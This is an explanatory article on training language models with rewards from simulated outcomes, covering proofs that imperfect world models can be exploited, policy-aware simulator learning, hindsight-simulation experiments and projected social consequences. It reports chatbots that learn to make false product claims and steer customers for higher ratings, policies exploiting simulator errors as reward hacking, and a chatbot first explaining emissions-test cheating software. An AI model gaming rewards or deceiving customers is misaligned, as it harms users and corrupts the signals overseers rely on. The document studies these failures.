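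A small policy change can raise the simulated score while lowering the real one whenever the gradients of the two scores point in different directions, however small the angle between them. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, any step that raises the simulated score lowers the real one. Otherwise, they point in the same direction at every policy in some region. The paper proves that the two scores then rank all policies the same way, including those outside the region, which makes the simulator equivalent. The agreement extends beyond the region because a policy's total reward is a ratio of polynomials in its probabilities, and a relation between two such functions that holds in a small region holds everywhere.

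Better predictions usually narrow the angle between the gradients, which makes the reversals smaller. They remove the reversals only if the gradients line up completely, and there is no reason to expect that from a simulator learned from limited data.

The theorem still applies if the set contains only policies within some small distance of the best score, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state.

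The theorem does not cover a finite list of policies, such as five finished chatbots that a developer chooses between. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that a finite list always allows an imperfect substitute that never reverses the true ranking, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor condition that their proof needs. Simulators have no such guarantee. The paper's counterexample has three policies: one that always earns the reward, one that never does, and one that earns it in only one of two states. Every possible simulator ranks these three correctly, so there is no imperfect but safe ranking, and also nothing to exploit. It is not known in general which finite lists are safe.

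### Exploitation and reward hacking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every case of exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking in Skalse and colleagues' sense, with a second reward function in place of the simulator. Given two policies that the simulator ranks wrongly, this function adds points for each action that the worse policy takes more often than the better one in a given real-world state, and subtracts points for each action it takes less often. The worse policy then scores higher in the real world, without any simulator. In the loan example, the function might add points for every month with a $299 payment and subtract points for every month with a $166 payment.

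The new rule reproduces only that one reversal. It may rank every other pair of policies differently from the simulator, so developers can't use the translation to repair a simulator by editing its reward.

Reward hacking can't always be rewritten as exploitation. Suppose the true reward is higher for short answers and a faulty reward is higher for long ones. The two rewards then rank a terse chatbot and a wordy one in opposite orders. But neither reward depends on what happens after the answer, so a chatbot's total under either reward is the same in every simulator, and changing the simulator can't reverse the ranking.

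### The safe horizon

Few developers would worry about a reversal of 0.0005. The paper therefore sets a tolerance ε and counts a reversal only if one policy leads by more than ε in the simulator while the other leads by more than ε in reality. For rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal exists as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

As before, δ is the largest one-step error over all states and actions. The formula follows from Lobel and Parr's limit. If both leads exceed ε, the simulator's errors on the two policies add up to more than 2ε, so at least one exceeds ε. The reversal therefore can't happen at any horizon where the limit is at most ε, and H is the longest such horizon.

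With a tolerance of one step's full reward (ε = 1), the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. A one-step error of δ = 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, gives 101 steps, about nine times as many.

The machine with two oils shows that the formula cannot be relaxed, and the paper proves this with an example of the same form. At an effective horizon of 11 days, the harmless oil earns 11 and the destructive one earns 10, so a simulator that confuses them causes a reversal of exactly 1. At 101 days, the simulator's forecast for any single day is just as accurate, but the harmless oil earns the maximum of 101 and the destructive one earns only 50.5.

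Improving accuracy extends the safe horizon only a little, partly because the tolerance stays at 1 while the largest possible total grows with the number of steps. A reversal of 1 is 9 per cent of that total at 11 steps but only 1 per cent at 101. If a developer instead tolerates reversals of up to a tenth of the largest possible total, Lobel and Parr's limit gives a safe horizon of 1 + 1/(9δ), which grows almost in proportion to the accuracy.

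| One-step error δ | Safe horizon, tolerating a reversal of 1 | Safe horizon, tolerating a tenth of the largest total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

With an effective horizon of 11 steps, a reward 11 steps ahead still counts for 35 per cent of its value, and later rewards still count, but for less. The safe horizon therefore limits how heavily the training objective may weigh distant rewards, so a developer can't read it directly as the maximum number of steps in a rollout.

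### How far this applies to language models

The theorem covers worlds with a finite number of states and actions. Text meets this condition in principle, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens. But the outcome of advice also depends on a borrower's income, health and employer, and the chatbot sees only what she types. The paper leaves continuous and partly hidden states to future work.

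The theorem also assumes a set of policies in which every probability can change independently. A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible texts, so changing its answer to one question also changes its answers to others. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the limited set of policies the model can represent. The argument from two gradients still proves that a reversed pair exists if some change in the weights raises the simulated score and lowers the real one, but it no longer proves that such a change exists for every imperfect simulator.

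Even where the theorem applies, training may never reach the reversed pair. In the example with p and q, training on the simulated score would raise both probabilities equally. Raising each by 0.1 would increase the simulated score by 0.2 and the real score by 0.201. The harmful change requires moving p and q in opposite directions, which barely raises the simulated score. Exploitation becomes likely when exploiting an error earns a large reward, as with the vanishing fireballs, or late in training, when the policy has already made the improvements that raise both scores.

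The safe horizon is a worst case, partly because it assumes that the errors fall where they do the most damage, which they rarely do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares its limit with the actual reversals in worlds of three states, using an effective horizon of 10 and policies that choose between two actions with the same probabilities in every state. One simulator had a δ of 0.64 and a largest reversal of 4.35, against a limit of 8.52. Another was less accurate, with a δ of 0.81, but its largest reversal was only 0.66. A third had a δ of 0.14 and caused no reversal.

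The formula also uses the largest error for any state and action, however rare. If a language model that simulates borrowers is completely wrong about one unusual conversation, δ is 1, and the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 falls to two steps. An accuracy of 95 per cent on a test set is an average and gives little information about this maximum. Nobody can check every conversation, so developers cannot calculate a useful safe horizon for such a simulator.

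δ also doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. The $60 wage error in the loan example makes the predicted bank balance wrong after one month. If the balance is part of the state and the simulator predicts a single exact value for it, the predicted and real states don't overlap, so δ is 1, as it would be for a $6,000 error.

### Fitting the simulator against its exploiters

A simulator doesn't have to be equally accurate everywhere if developers can find the errors that a policy would exploit. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose choosing the simulator by its worst error on any policy's total reward. In their objective, the policy π is an opponent that looks for the largest error, and the simulator is adjusted to make that error small:

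minimise over simulators [ maximum over policies π of |V_real(π) − V_sim(π)| ].

Developers usually fit a simulator by maximum likelihood, which means making the recorded next states as probable as possible. This favours average accuracy over the recordings. Dann and colleagues point out that a simulator could be 99 per cent accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step that a policy can learn to repeat. Maximum likelihood can also lead a small network to use much of its capacity on details that affect no policy's reward, such as the static on a television in the background of a robot's camera image.

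Nobody can calculate the objective directly, because it requires the real total reward of every possible policy. Dann and colleagues replace it with one-step errors, which they measure by Wasserstein distance, the average distance predicted outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. An error of $6,000 therefore counts a hundred times as much as an error of $60. A network called a discriminator estimates the distance by learning to tell real next states from predicted ones. The method repeats four steps.

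1. A data-collecting policy acts in the real environment, and the developers record what happens.
2. The discriminator learns to give real next states higher scores than predicted ones.
3. The simulator learns to predict next states that the discriminator scores highly.
4. The data-collecting policy learns to seek situations in which the real and predicted next states receive very different scores.

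In the last step, the policy also earns some reward for doing the actual task. Otherwise it might produce complicated but useless events, such as a fallen robot tumbling around. This method sends the policy into situations where the simulator is unreliable to collect data, whereas MOPO and MOReL keep it away from them.

### What the guarantee covers

Dann and colleagues prove that the simulator's worst error on any policy's total reward is at most γL times the largest total one-step error that any policy can accumulate in the real environment. Here L measures how strongly the simulated total changes when the state changes. Training a policy to accumulate one-step errors is therefore a way to look for weaknesses in the simulator. If even the best such policy accumulates little error, the simulator has no large exploits.

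This relation is called a duality, but the proof works in only one direction. A large one-step prediction error may not affect any reward. A policy that seeks errors could keep observing the television static, so the task reward in the fourth step matters.

A further guarantee bounds the simulator's worst error in terms of its average one-step error in the collected data, multiplied by a coverage constant κ. κ is the largest ratio of how often some policy visits a situation to how often that situation appears in the data. If a policy can spend half its time in a situation that makes up 1 per cent of the data, κ is at least 50. If the data never include that situation, the guarantee fails. Collecting data where the errors are large should reduce κ, but the theorem assumes that κ is finite and doesn't prove that the method will make it so.

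Dann and colleagues also prove that the contest between simulator and data collection converges when both sides use learning algorithms whose average regret shrinks to zero. Regret is the difference between an algorithm's results and those of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The proof relies on a payoff that is convex in the simulator's predicted probabilities, which means roughly that any local minimum is also the global minimum. The payoff isn't generally convex in the weights of a neural network, so the proof doesn't fully cover the networks in their experiments.

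### Experiments in simulated physics

In a small demonstration, an agent had to cross a plane through a gap in a wall, where a strong wind pushed it downwards. Random movement produced too little data from the gap for the simulator to learn the wind. The discriminator detected large errors at the wall and in the gap, so the method collected more data there, and the final simulator predicted the downward push.

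Dann and colleagues then tested prediction error on five simulated bodies and mechanisms. They deliberately excluded most difficult situations, such as contact with the ground or a joint reaching its limit, from the initial data. The table gives the typical size of the prediction error, so lower is better.

| Task | Maximum likelihood, all situations | Policy-aware, all situations | Maximum likelihood, difficult situations | Policy-aware, difficult situations |
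|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 |
| Reacher | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 |

The new method had lower error in the difficult situations on all five tasks. On the pendulum, its average error rose, which fits the aim of giving up some accuracy where it matters less. But the comparison was unequal because the maximum-likelihood simulator was trained only on the biased initial data, while the policy-aware method allowed new data to be collected from the situations missing from that data. Any extra data that included those situations would probably have produced some of the improvement.

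In a stronger test, each method collected a million steps from the real environment, which was again a physics program, and produced a simulator. Dann and colleagues then trained a new policy entirely in that simulator and measured its reward in the real environment. With the policy-aware method, the new policies came close to the best possible reward on all four tasks, which were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, swinging up a pendulum, and reaching for a target with an arm. The comparison method collected data by pursuing the task reward alone, and its new policies failed on every task except balancing.

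In this test, Dann and colleagues used the minimax contest only to collect data, then fitted a separate simulator to these data by ordinary maximum likelihood. Both methods fitted their final simulators this way, so the difference in results comes from the data. This is good evidence for looking for a simulator's errors before training a policy in it, but weaker evidence for replacing maximum likelihood. The guarantees for the adversarially trained simulator also don't automatically apply to the separate one.

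### Access to real outcomes

The method needs a real environment in which a policy can try any action that might expose a prediction error. When that environment is a physics program, this takes only computing time. The loan chatbot's developers turned to simulation to avoid testing advice on real borrowers and waiting a year for the results. The method would require them to do both, using the advice whose consequences the simulator predicts least accurately.

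For applications that don't allow a free choice of data, Dann and colleagues suggest giving more weight to informative examples in a fixed data set, but they didn't test this. Reweighting can't help with advice that nobody in the data received.

They tested only control tasks and propose language models as future work. They argue that the same objective suits reward models in RLHF, where training pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates and people correct those ratings in the next round. People can correct a rating within minutes if the fault is visible in the answer, but if the fault is in a prediction about the borrower's finances next winter, a rater today can only make another prediction.

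## An advice chatbot rated on simulated outcomes

Liang and colleagues trained a shopping chatbot on ratings from simulated customers who had already learned how their purchases turned out, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). When they instead trained the same chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, it learned to make false claims about the products, which it mostly didn't do with hindsight ratings. The experiment is weaker evidence for training on forecasts in general, because the simulator probably only had to look up the features of the chosen product.

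### Why early ratings reward false claims

In one test conversation, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The shop offered three sets, at $1,021, $1,486 and $1,816. All three had 4K resolution, which is less sharp, but only the chatbot could see this. The chatbot trained on early ratings said the two cheaper sets had 8K, and the customer chose the one for $1,021, pleased to save $465. The chatbot trained with hindsight said none of the three had 8K, and the customer bought nothing.

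As in the loan example, foresight feedback rewards the chatbot for raising the customer's expectations. Unlike true statements, false ones can do this even when the product is bad. The chatbot therefore learns to invent or exaggerate good features and leave out or play down bad ones, which Liang and colleagues call *positive illusion*. Hiring professional raters doesn't solve the problem, because they form their expectations from the same conversation.

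### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define the two kinds of feedback as averages over possible states of the world. Let s be one such state, for example a list of which televisions have 8K, and let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the utility the customer can expect if the world is in state s and the customer acts as someone in state of mind z would. It adds up the rewards of all later steps, with distant steps discounted by γ as in the simulation lemma. The two values are

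foresight value = Σ b(s | z) · EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) · EU(s, z),

where both sums run over all states. b(s | z) is the probability that the customer gives to state s after the conversation, and w(s) is the probability that the simulator gives to it.

Suppose that buying an 8K set is worth 1 to the customer, buying one without 8K is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the false claim leaves the customer 95 per cent sure that the $1,021 set has 8K, the foresight value of the purchase is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If the simulator gives the set a 10 per cent chance of having 8K, the hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The truthful reply leads to no purchase, which is worth 0 either way. The false claim therefore scores higher than the truthful reply under foresight feedback and lower under hindsight feedback.

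The chatbot can change b through what it writes. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt so that the chatbot can't change w too. The customer's state of mind z still appears in the hindsight value, because advice is supposed to affect what people buy.

For convenience, the definitions assume that the customer and the simulator agree on how actions lead to outcomes and differ only in their beliefs about the state of the world. Every prediction error is therefore an error in b or w. The definition of hindsight value does not require w to be accurate.

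### From conversation to update

In the shop experiment, one training example comes about as follows.

1. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, plays a customer who needs a certain feature and sees three options. Some customers can see the prices, and some also want the cheapest suitable product.
2. The customer asks the chatbot for help. The chatbot's prompt lists the features of each option, which the customer cannot see.
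3. The model playing the customer reasons in writing, then chooses option A, B or C or decides to buy nothing.
4. The simulator supplies the outcome, such as whether the chosen television has 8K.
5. The customer goes through the same steps with the chatbot of a second shop, then picks the shop with the more satisfactory service.
6. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers like those in the preferred conversation.

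With immediate feedback, the customer compares the shops without step 4. With partial hindsight, the customer learns only about the product they bought. With full hindsight, which Liang and colleagues call oracle hindsight, the customer also learns about the other options.

The chatbots were two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each was trained on 10,000 comparisons and tested on 1,200 new scenarios. Generating the comparisons took more than two days of computing, and training took one to two days.

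The simulator runs before the chatbot's training starts. One algorithm, direct preference optimization (DPO), then trains the chatbot directly on the recorded comparisons. The other, proximal policy optimization (PPO), follows the usual RLHF procedure of training a reward model on the comparisons and using its scores as the reward. The reward model receives the prompt and the answer but not the outcome, so it has to predict how a customer with hindsight would have judged the answer.

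Liang and colleagues later added two settings, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, built in the same way as the shop. Each product, restaurant or course has eight attributes, such as screen size, wine list or certification. Each attribute's description is positive, negative or missing, which allows 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. In the version published in July 2026, they report that hindsight feedback did substantially better than immediate feedback in all three settings.

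### High ratings and bad purchases

True utility in the shop is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the product lacks the feature they need, and 1 if the product has it. If the customer also cares about price, the score for a suitable product is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if such a customer needs an 8K set and pays $1,860 when the cheapest one costs $1,438, the utility is 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77.

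The table shows the results Liang and colleagues report for Llama-2-7B, and those of a later test using a smaller simulator. Both scores run from −1 to 1.

| Training algorithm | Feedback | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Full hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, small simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
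| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Full hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |

During training with immediate feedback, the rating rose while true utility fell. A rating of 0.97 corresponds to about 4.9 on the original scale of 1 to 5. Only an unsuitable purchase has a utility below 0, and none is below −1, so an average true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of customers bought a product without the feature they needed. On average, customers would have done better to buy nothing.

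Immediate feedback did more damage with PPO than with DPO, probably because PPO keeps producing new answers and reinforcing those with the highest scores, while DPO learns only from recorded conversations. A third algorithm, SimPO, also learns from recorded comparisons and gave a true utility of −0.49.

Training with hindsight made true utility positive, but still well below 1. Even a perfect adviser could not average 1, because some shops have nothing suitable. If positive, negative and missing descriptions were equally common, a perfect adviser would average about 0.70, the share of customers with a suitable product among their three options. The chatbots trained with hindsight probably scored far below that.

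Partial hindsight can miss a chatbot's false statements about products the customer did not buy. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but could not see the prices. Two dishwashers had such racks, at $770 and $950. The chatbot said that the $950 one was the only suitable option, and the customer bought it. The customer's true utility was 770 / 950 = 0.81, but a rater who learns only about the purchased dishwasher has no reason to deduct anything, because it does have adjustable racks.

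The same gap helps a chatbot avoid a low rating when it wrongly says nothing in the shop is suitable, because a customer who then buys nothing has no product to check. Ratings based on partial hindsight therefore penalise false praise much more reliably than false discouragement.

Full hindsight closes this gap, but it raised true utility by only about 0.05. Liang and colleagues infer from this small difference that the harm comes mainly from people's wrong predictions rather than from hidden information. These two causes are hard to separate in this shop, because customers mispredict their satisfaction with a television only when they cannot see its features.

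### How much the simulator had to predict

How much these results show about simulated rewards depends on what information the simulator had. In the January 2025 version of the paper, Liang and colleagues say that after the purchase the system supplies "ground truth information about the outcome" and that the customer then observes the product's revealed features. But in that version's introduction, they say that the method has no privileged information on real outcomes.

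By June 2025, Liang and colleagues had changed their description of this step. They now say that a world model simulates the outcome, and they compare a large simulator with a small one. They print the prompts for the purchase, the rating and the comparison between shops, but no prompt for the simulator.

The simulator very likely had the product's feature list, given how the shop was designed. The experimenters chose each product's price range and features in separate steps, so a simulator given only "television, $1,021" could do little better than guess its resolution. Ratings based on guesses would not have distinguished true claims from false ones, so they would have done little to make the chatbot more truthful. The statement about privileged information may mean only that no real customer bought these invented products.

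With the list at hand, the simulator has to find one of eight attributes and compare it with the customer's requirement. This is closer to checking a fact than to forecasting, because the television's resolution is already fixed and doesn't depend on chance. The simulator doesn't have to predict whether the television will break after a year or whether the customer will stop using it. The course setting is no harder in this respect, since its attributes include certification and career support but not whether a student later finds work.

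The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot becomes more truthful when raters learn the relevant facts before they rate. It provides much less evidence about a simulator that must predict a borrower's finances over twelve months.

Only the test with the small simulator bears on prediction errors. Liang and colleagues replaced the simulator, Llama-3.1-70B, with the chatbot's own model, Llama-2-7B, which they say simulates outcomes less accurately. With PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12 and the satisfaction rating rose from 0.41 to 0.49. A policy that exploited the weaker simulator would produce this pattern, but the changes are only one to two times the reported variation. Even with the small simulator, the chatbot did far better than when trained on immediate feedback. The comparison includes no error rate for either simulator, so it is unclear how much inaccuracy the method withstood.

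Liang and colleagues also suggest applying hindsight to programming, though they did not test this. For example, a user asks for code that fits a curve to some data, and one answer matches every point because it has fitted the random noise. A rater might prefer that answer on sight, but running the code on new data would show that it predicts badly. Unlike the loan and shopping cases, this one needs no simulator, because running the code produces a real outcome within seconds. The new data may still differ from what the user encounters later.

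### Tests with people

Liang and colleagues also tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with people. Both were trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. They recruited 200 participants online and gave each one shopping scenario and a required feature. Ten participants used each chatbot in each of the ten scenarios. They could ask about the feature and the price, and received replies the chatbots had generated in advance.

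After deciding what, if anything, to buy, participants rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, while those who had bought nothing learned nothing new. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could keep or return the product. The regret rate is based on that last choice.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
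| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally. A company that collected only these early ratings could not have known that one of the chatbots was misleading its customers. Liang and colleagues found that people who gave higher early ratings to the chatbot trained on hindsight also tended to get better outcomes, but they found no significant correlation for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback. The rate of false claims across the ten scenarios was 80 per cent with immediate feedback and 0 per cent with hindsight.

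Simulated customers rated the Llama-2-7B chatbot trained with DPO and immediate feedback about 4.9 out of 5, while human participants rated the Llama-3-8B version only 3.74. These ratings are for different models, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that part of the gain in simulated satisfaction did not carry over to people. In a separate check on ten scenarios, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 participants every time. With so few scenarios, that result is still compatible with an agreement rate as low as 74 per cent across scenarios in general.

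The difference in true utility is highly statistically significant (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸), but that value matches a test that treats all 200 participants as independent. Everyone in the same scenario with the same chatbot drew on the same prepared replies, so the study has only ten independent samples of each chatbot's behaviour. The hindsight version did better in most of the ten scenarios. The results are good evidence that its answers in these scenarios helped people choose, but weaker evidence about its answers to other questions.

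The study tested how real people respond to the advice, which a simulated customer can only approximate, but not whether the simulator's predictions match real outcomes. The products were invented, the participants spent no money, and the outcome they saw came from the experimenters' descriptions. The experiment lasted about five minutes, so participants could not discover that a television with the right resolution was a poor purchase for other reasons.

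### Truthfulness outside the shop

Training on shopping advice also changed how the chatbots answered unrelated questions. Liang and colleagues tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that language models tend to answer falsely, using a version in which the model chooses between one true and one false answer. Hindsight training raised accuracy above the original model's, while training on immediate feedback lowered it.

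In another test, HaluEval, the model judges whether a text contains invented information. The answer is yes or no, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5. Liang and colleagues report these scores for Llama-3-8B.

| Type of text judged | Before training | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Dialogue | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

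On questions and summaries, the two trained models differ mostly because immediate feedback lowered scores by 7 percentage points on each, while hindsight raised them by only 1 or 2. The clearest gain from hindsight was 4 points, on dialogue.

The models ranked in a similar order on a test of privacy judgments. They judged whether it is acceptable to use certain personal information for a certain purpose, and were scored by correlation. The original Llama-3-8B scored 0.615, the version trained with immediate feedback 0.603, and the version trained with hindsight 0.664.

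These results make it less likely that the chatbot learned only a narrow rule about product lists. One explanation is that false claims about a television and false answers to general questions depend partly on the same tendencies in the model, so training that changes one also changes the other. But none of these benchmarks requires anyone to forecast an outcome, so they cannot test whether a chatbot exploits a biased simulator.

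### What independence secures

Liang and colleagues claim that simulator errors are independent of the chatbot's words. This holds if the simulator receives only the customer's purchase, because two conversations that end in the same purchase then have the same expected outcome, errors included. For example, calling the $1,021 television the best in the world does not raise the chance that the simulated set has 8K. This removes the incentive behind the false claims in the immediate-feedback experiment.

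The protection depends on how developers divide the simulation between models. The model that predicts the customer's choice has to read the conversation, since the choice depends on it, but the model that predicts what happens after the purchase must not see it. If a single language model wrote the whole story from conversation to outcome, it might treat the chatbot's claim about 8K as true and describe a customer satisfied with an 8K television. The chatbot could then improve the simulated outcome by making false claims.

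Some advice is hard to divide in this way. When a chatbot explains how to replace a car's brake pads, the result depends on whether the user tightens each bolt correctly, which depends on the wording of the instructions. The simulator therefore needs either the text itself or a very detailed account of what the user did, whereas in a shop it needs only the letter of the chosen option.

Even when customers rate the service with hindsight, they also read the conversation. Hindsight corrects false beliefs about the product, but the chatbot could still affect how customers judge the outcome. For example, it might persuade a customer before the purchase that the difference between 4K and 8K is invisible, so that the customer is less disappointed when a 4K set arrives. The experiment limits this effect because the customer's prompt describes the feature as an absolute requirement, whereas a conversation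 can change real customers' preferences.

The reward model in PPO is not independent of the chatbot either, because it takes the chatbot's answers directly as input. If it overrates an answer, that answer earns a higher reward regardless of what the simulator predicted. This did no visible harm in these experiments, since PPO and DPO reached the same true utility of 0.18 with partial hindsight.

### Steering customers to an overrated product

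The chatbot can still influence which product the customer buys, just as it could steer the borrower towards the $9,000 loan. In an example with invented numbers, a shop sells two products. Product A is worth 0.2 to the customer, but its simulated value is 0.8. Product B's true and simulated values are both 0.6. For simplicity, the reward is the simulated value of whatever the customer buys.

| Share of customers who buy A | Average reward | Average true utility |
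|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Steering a customer from B to A raises the reward by 0.2 and lowers true utility by 0.4. The simulator doesn't take the conversation as input, so its error on A is 0.6 whatever the chatbot writes, but training still pushes the chatbot to recommend A.

The general case is similar. Let p(a) be the probability that the customer chooses option a, and e(a) the simulator's error on that option, meaning its predicted value minus the true one. Then

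average reward − average true utility = Σ p(a) · e(a).

Given independence, e does not depend on the chatbot's text, but p does because the chatbot gives advice. Simulator errors that are equal for all options are harmless, since adding a constant to every simulated score leaves the update unchanged. With two options, unequal errors also preserve the ranking if they differ by less than the true values do. Here the errors differ by 0.6 and the true values by only 0.4, so the ranking reverses. If the simulator had scored A at 0.5 instead of 0.8, it would still have overrated A, but training would have favoured B.

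The chatbot may not need to say anything false to steer customers. It can mention A first, describe A's strengths at length and answer questions about B briefly. A test of truthfulness would not detect this. But some customers would choose B if they had accurate information about both products, and exaggerating may be the surest way to sell them A. A biased simulator could therefore bring back an incentive for false claims, this time only in favour of the products it overrates.

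The shop experiment was unlikely to produce steering on a large scale. A large simulator with the feature list makes few mistakes, and a random misreading of one television doesn't help the chatbot predict which set the simulator will overrate next. But the chatbot could learn to exploit a systematic misreading. If the small simulator often treated "resolution not specified" as 8K, the chatbot could earn higher ratings by recommending televisions with no listed resolution. The averages in the small-simulator test can't show whether this happened. A direct test would give the simulator a known error about one kind of product, then measure whether training makes the chatbot recommend that kind more often.

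Systematic errors are easier to imagine when the simulator has no feature list. A language model that predicts satisfaction from a product's name might overrate heavily advertised brands, because its training text contains more praise for them. The chatbot could learn to recommend these brands in every conversation, even though no single recommendation changes the simulator's predictions for them.

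### What the theorem bounds

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about the length of the forecast. Someone who rates a product after a month misses what happens in the second year. Let D be the true difference in total utility between two chatbot policies, and D_N the difference when the rater sees only N steps of the outcome. If the reward of each step lies between r_min and r_max, then

|D_N − D| ≤ γᴺ⁺¹ · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

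The right-hand side is the largest difference the missing steps could make, and it shrinks exponentially as N grows. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, it is about 3.1 after 10 steps, 1.1 after 20 and 0.05 after 50.

This also extends to a rater who compares two outcomes and is more likely to choose the better one when the difference is larger. If one outcome is better by 1 in total and the rater's choices follow the logistic formula with a sensitivity of 1, a rater who could see everything would prefer it with probability 0.73. By the theorem, a rater who has seen 50 steps would prefer it with probability between 0.72 and 0.74. Hindsight feedback is therefore almost as good as feedback from someone who has seen the entire future, as long as the rater sees enough of the outcome.

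The proof compares a shortened view of real events with a complete view of the same events, and doesn't account for a simulator that predicts the wrong events. In the example of products A and B, the simulator overrates A by 0.6 no matter how many steps the rater sees. A longer forecast can even increase the total error, since compounding prediction errors may add more error than the extra steps remove.

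Liang and colleagues say that their theoretical result holds even if the outcomes come from the AI's own world model. They are right that the rating would still not depend on the customer's false expectations, because that requires only that the simulator ignore the conversation. But a higher simulated rating means a higher true utility only if the simulator ranks the customer's options correctly, at least where the options differ enough to matter.

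In the experiments, the comparisons, including the simulated outcomes, were recorded before training began, so updating the chatbot could not change them. If developers repeated the procedure and used the latest version of the chatbot as its own simulator each time, the updates would change both the advice and the predictions about it. An update that made the model's predictions about certain products more optimistic could then raise those products' simulated outcomes in the next round. Keeping an unchanged copy as the simulator would prevent this, though the copy would retain its original errors.

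Liang and colleagues expect the method to work better as language models become more capable, because more accurate simulators will help raters judge better. They also note that the same outcome can be worth different amounts to different people, and propose simulating outcomes for individual users. This would be harder for the simulator. In the shop, one feature list worked for every customer, but a personal forecast would also have to predict how a particular person will use the product and what they will eventually think of it.

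## Language-model projections of social consequences as safety feedback

The simulator in the shop experiment probably only had to look up one feature of a product. In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the much harder task of projecting how society might change over months or years if people acted on a chatbot's answer. The chatbot used the projection to rewrite its answer, and the rewritten answers became training data. A language-model judge usually preferred the results, but the paper doesn't measure how often the projections were right.

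### From an answer to its consequences

Most safety ratings depend on faults visible in the answer itself, such as an insult or instructions for making a weapon. Sun and colleagues want to catch harm that appears later. They cite Medicare Part D, an American drug-insurance programme for older people, which they say unexpectedly made access harder for people on low incomes.

The simulator is a language model that predicts which events could follow from an answer. It uses only what it learned from text such as news articles, without economic data or equations.

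1. The chatbot writes an answer.
2. The simulator lists events that the answer could cause if someone acted on it. It then lists what each of those events could cause, and continues level by level.
3. Each event gets a likelihood and a severity, both rated low, medium or high, and a time label that places it within days, months or years.
4. The search stops at a maximum number of levels, or earlier if every event on the latest level has a low likelihood.
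5. The procedure ranks the events by likelihood and severity and keeps the highest. For each one, a language model names groups of people it would affect, such as small-business owners or rural communities.
6. The simulator describes the concerns each group would have.
7. The chatbot reads these descriptions and a summary of the most critical events, then rewrites its answer.

Sun and colleagues give no value for the maximum number of levels, L_max, in their description of the method, so the time labels are the best guide to the time horizon.

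An event's likelihood label describes how likely it is if the earlier events in its chain have happened. Suppose "high" means a 70 per cent chance, and a chain contains four such events. The chance that all four happen is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. The last event is still labelled "high", so it can rank above a first-level event that is much more likely to happen.

The labels only determine which events the chatbot reads about before it rewrites the answer, and are never used as a reward. Sun and colleagues trained the chatbot with DPO, one of the algorithms from the shop experiment, using 12,000 prompts from a public dataset. DPO made the rewritten answers more likely than less preferred ones, presumably the originals. Sun and colleagues describe no step for removing rewritten answers that were based on wrong projections.

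A single pass also projects the consequences of only the original answer, whereas the simulator in the loan example compared four pieces of advice. If the rewritten answer is a refusal, it could leave the user worse off, and the procedure would miss this harm unless it ran again on the rewritten answer. Sun and colleagues say that developers can repeat the procedure until the answer stops changing.

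### The emissions software

In one of the paper's examples, the user leads an engineering team at a car company whose vehicles meet emission standards only under controlled conditions. The user asks how to write software that detects an emissions test and temporarily adjusts the engine to pass it. In its first answer, the chatbot explains the steps and offers more detail.

In the projection, authorities investigate the software and the public protests against possible manipulation of the tests. Later, people come to trust transparent emissions control more. The rewritten answer strongly advises against manipulating the tests, citing the projected consequences.

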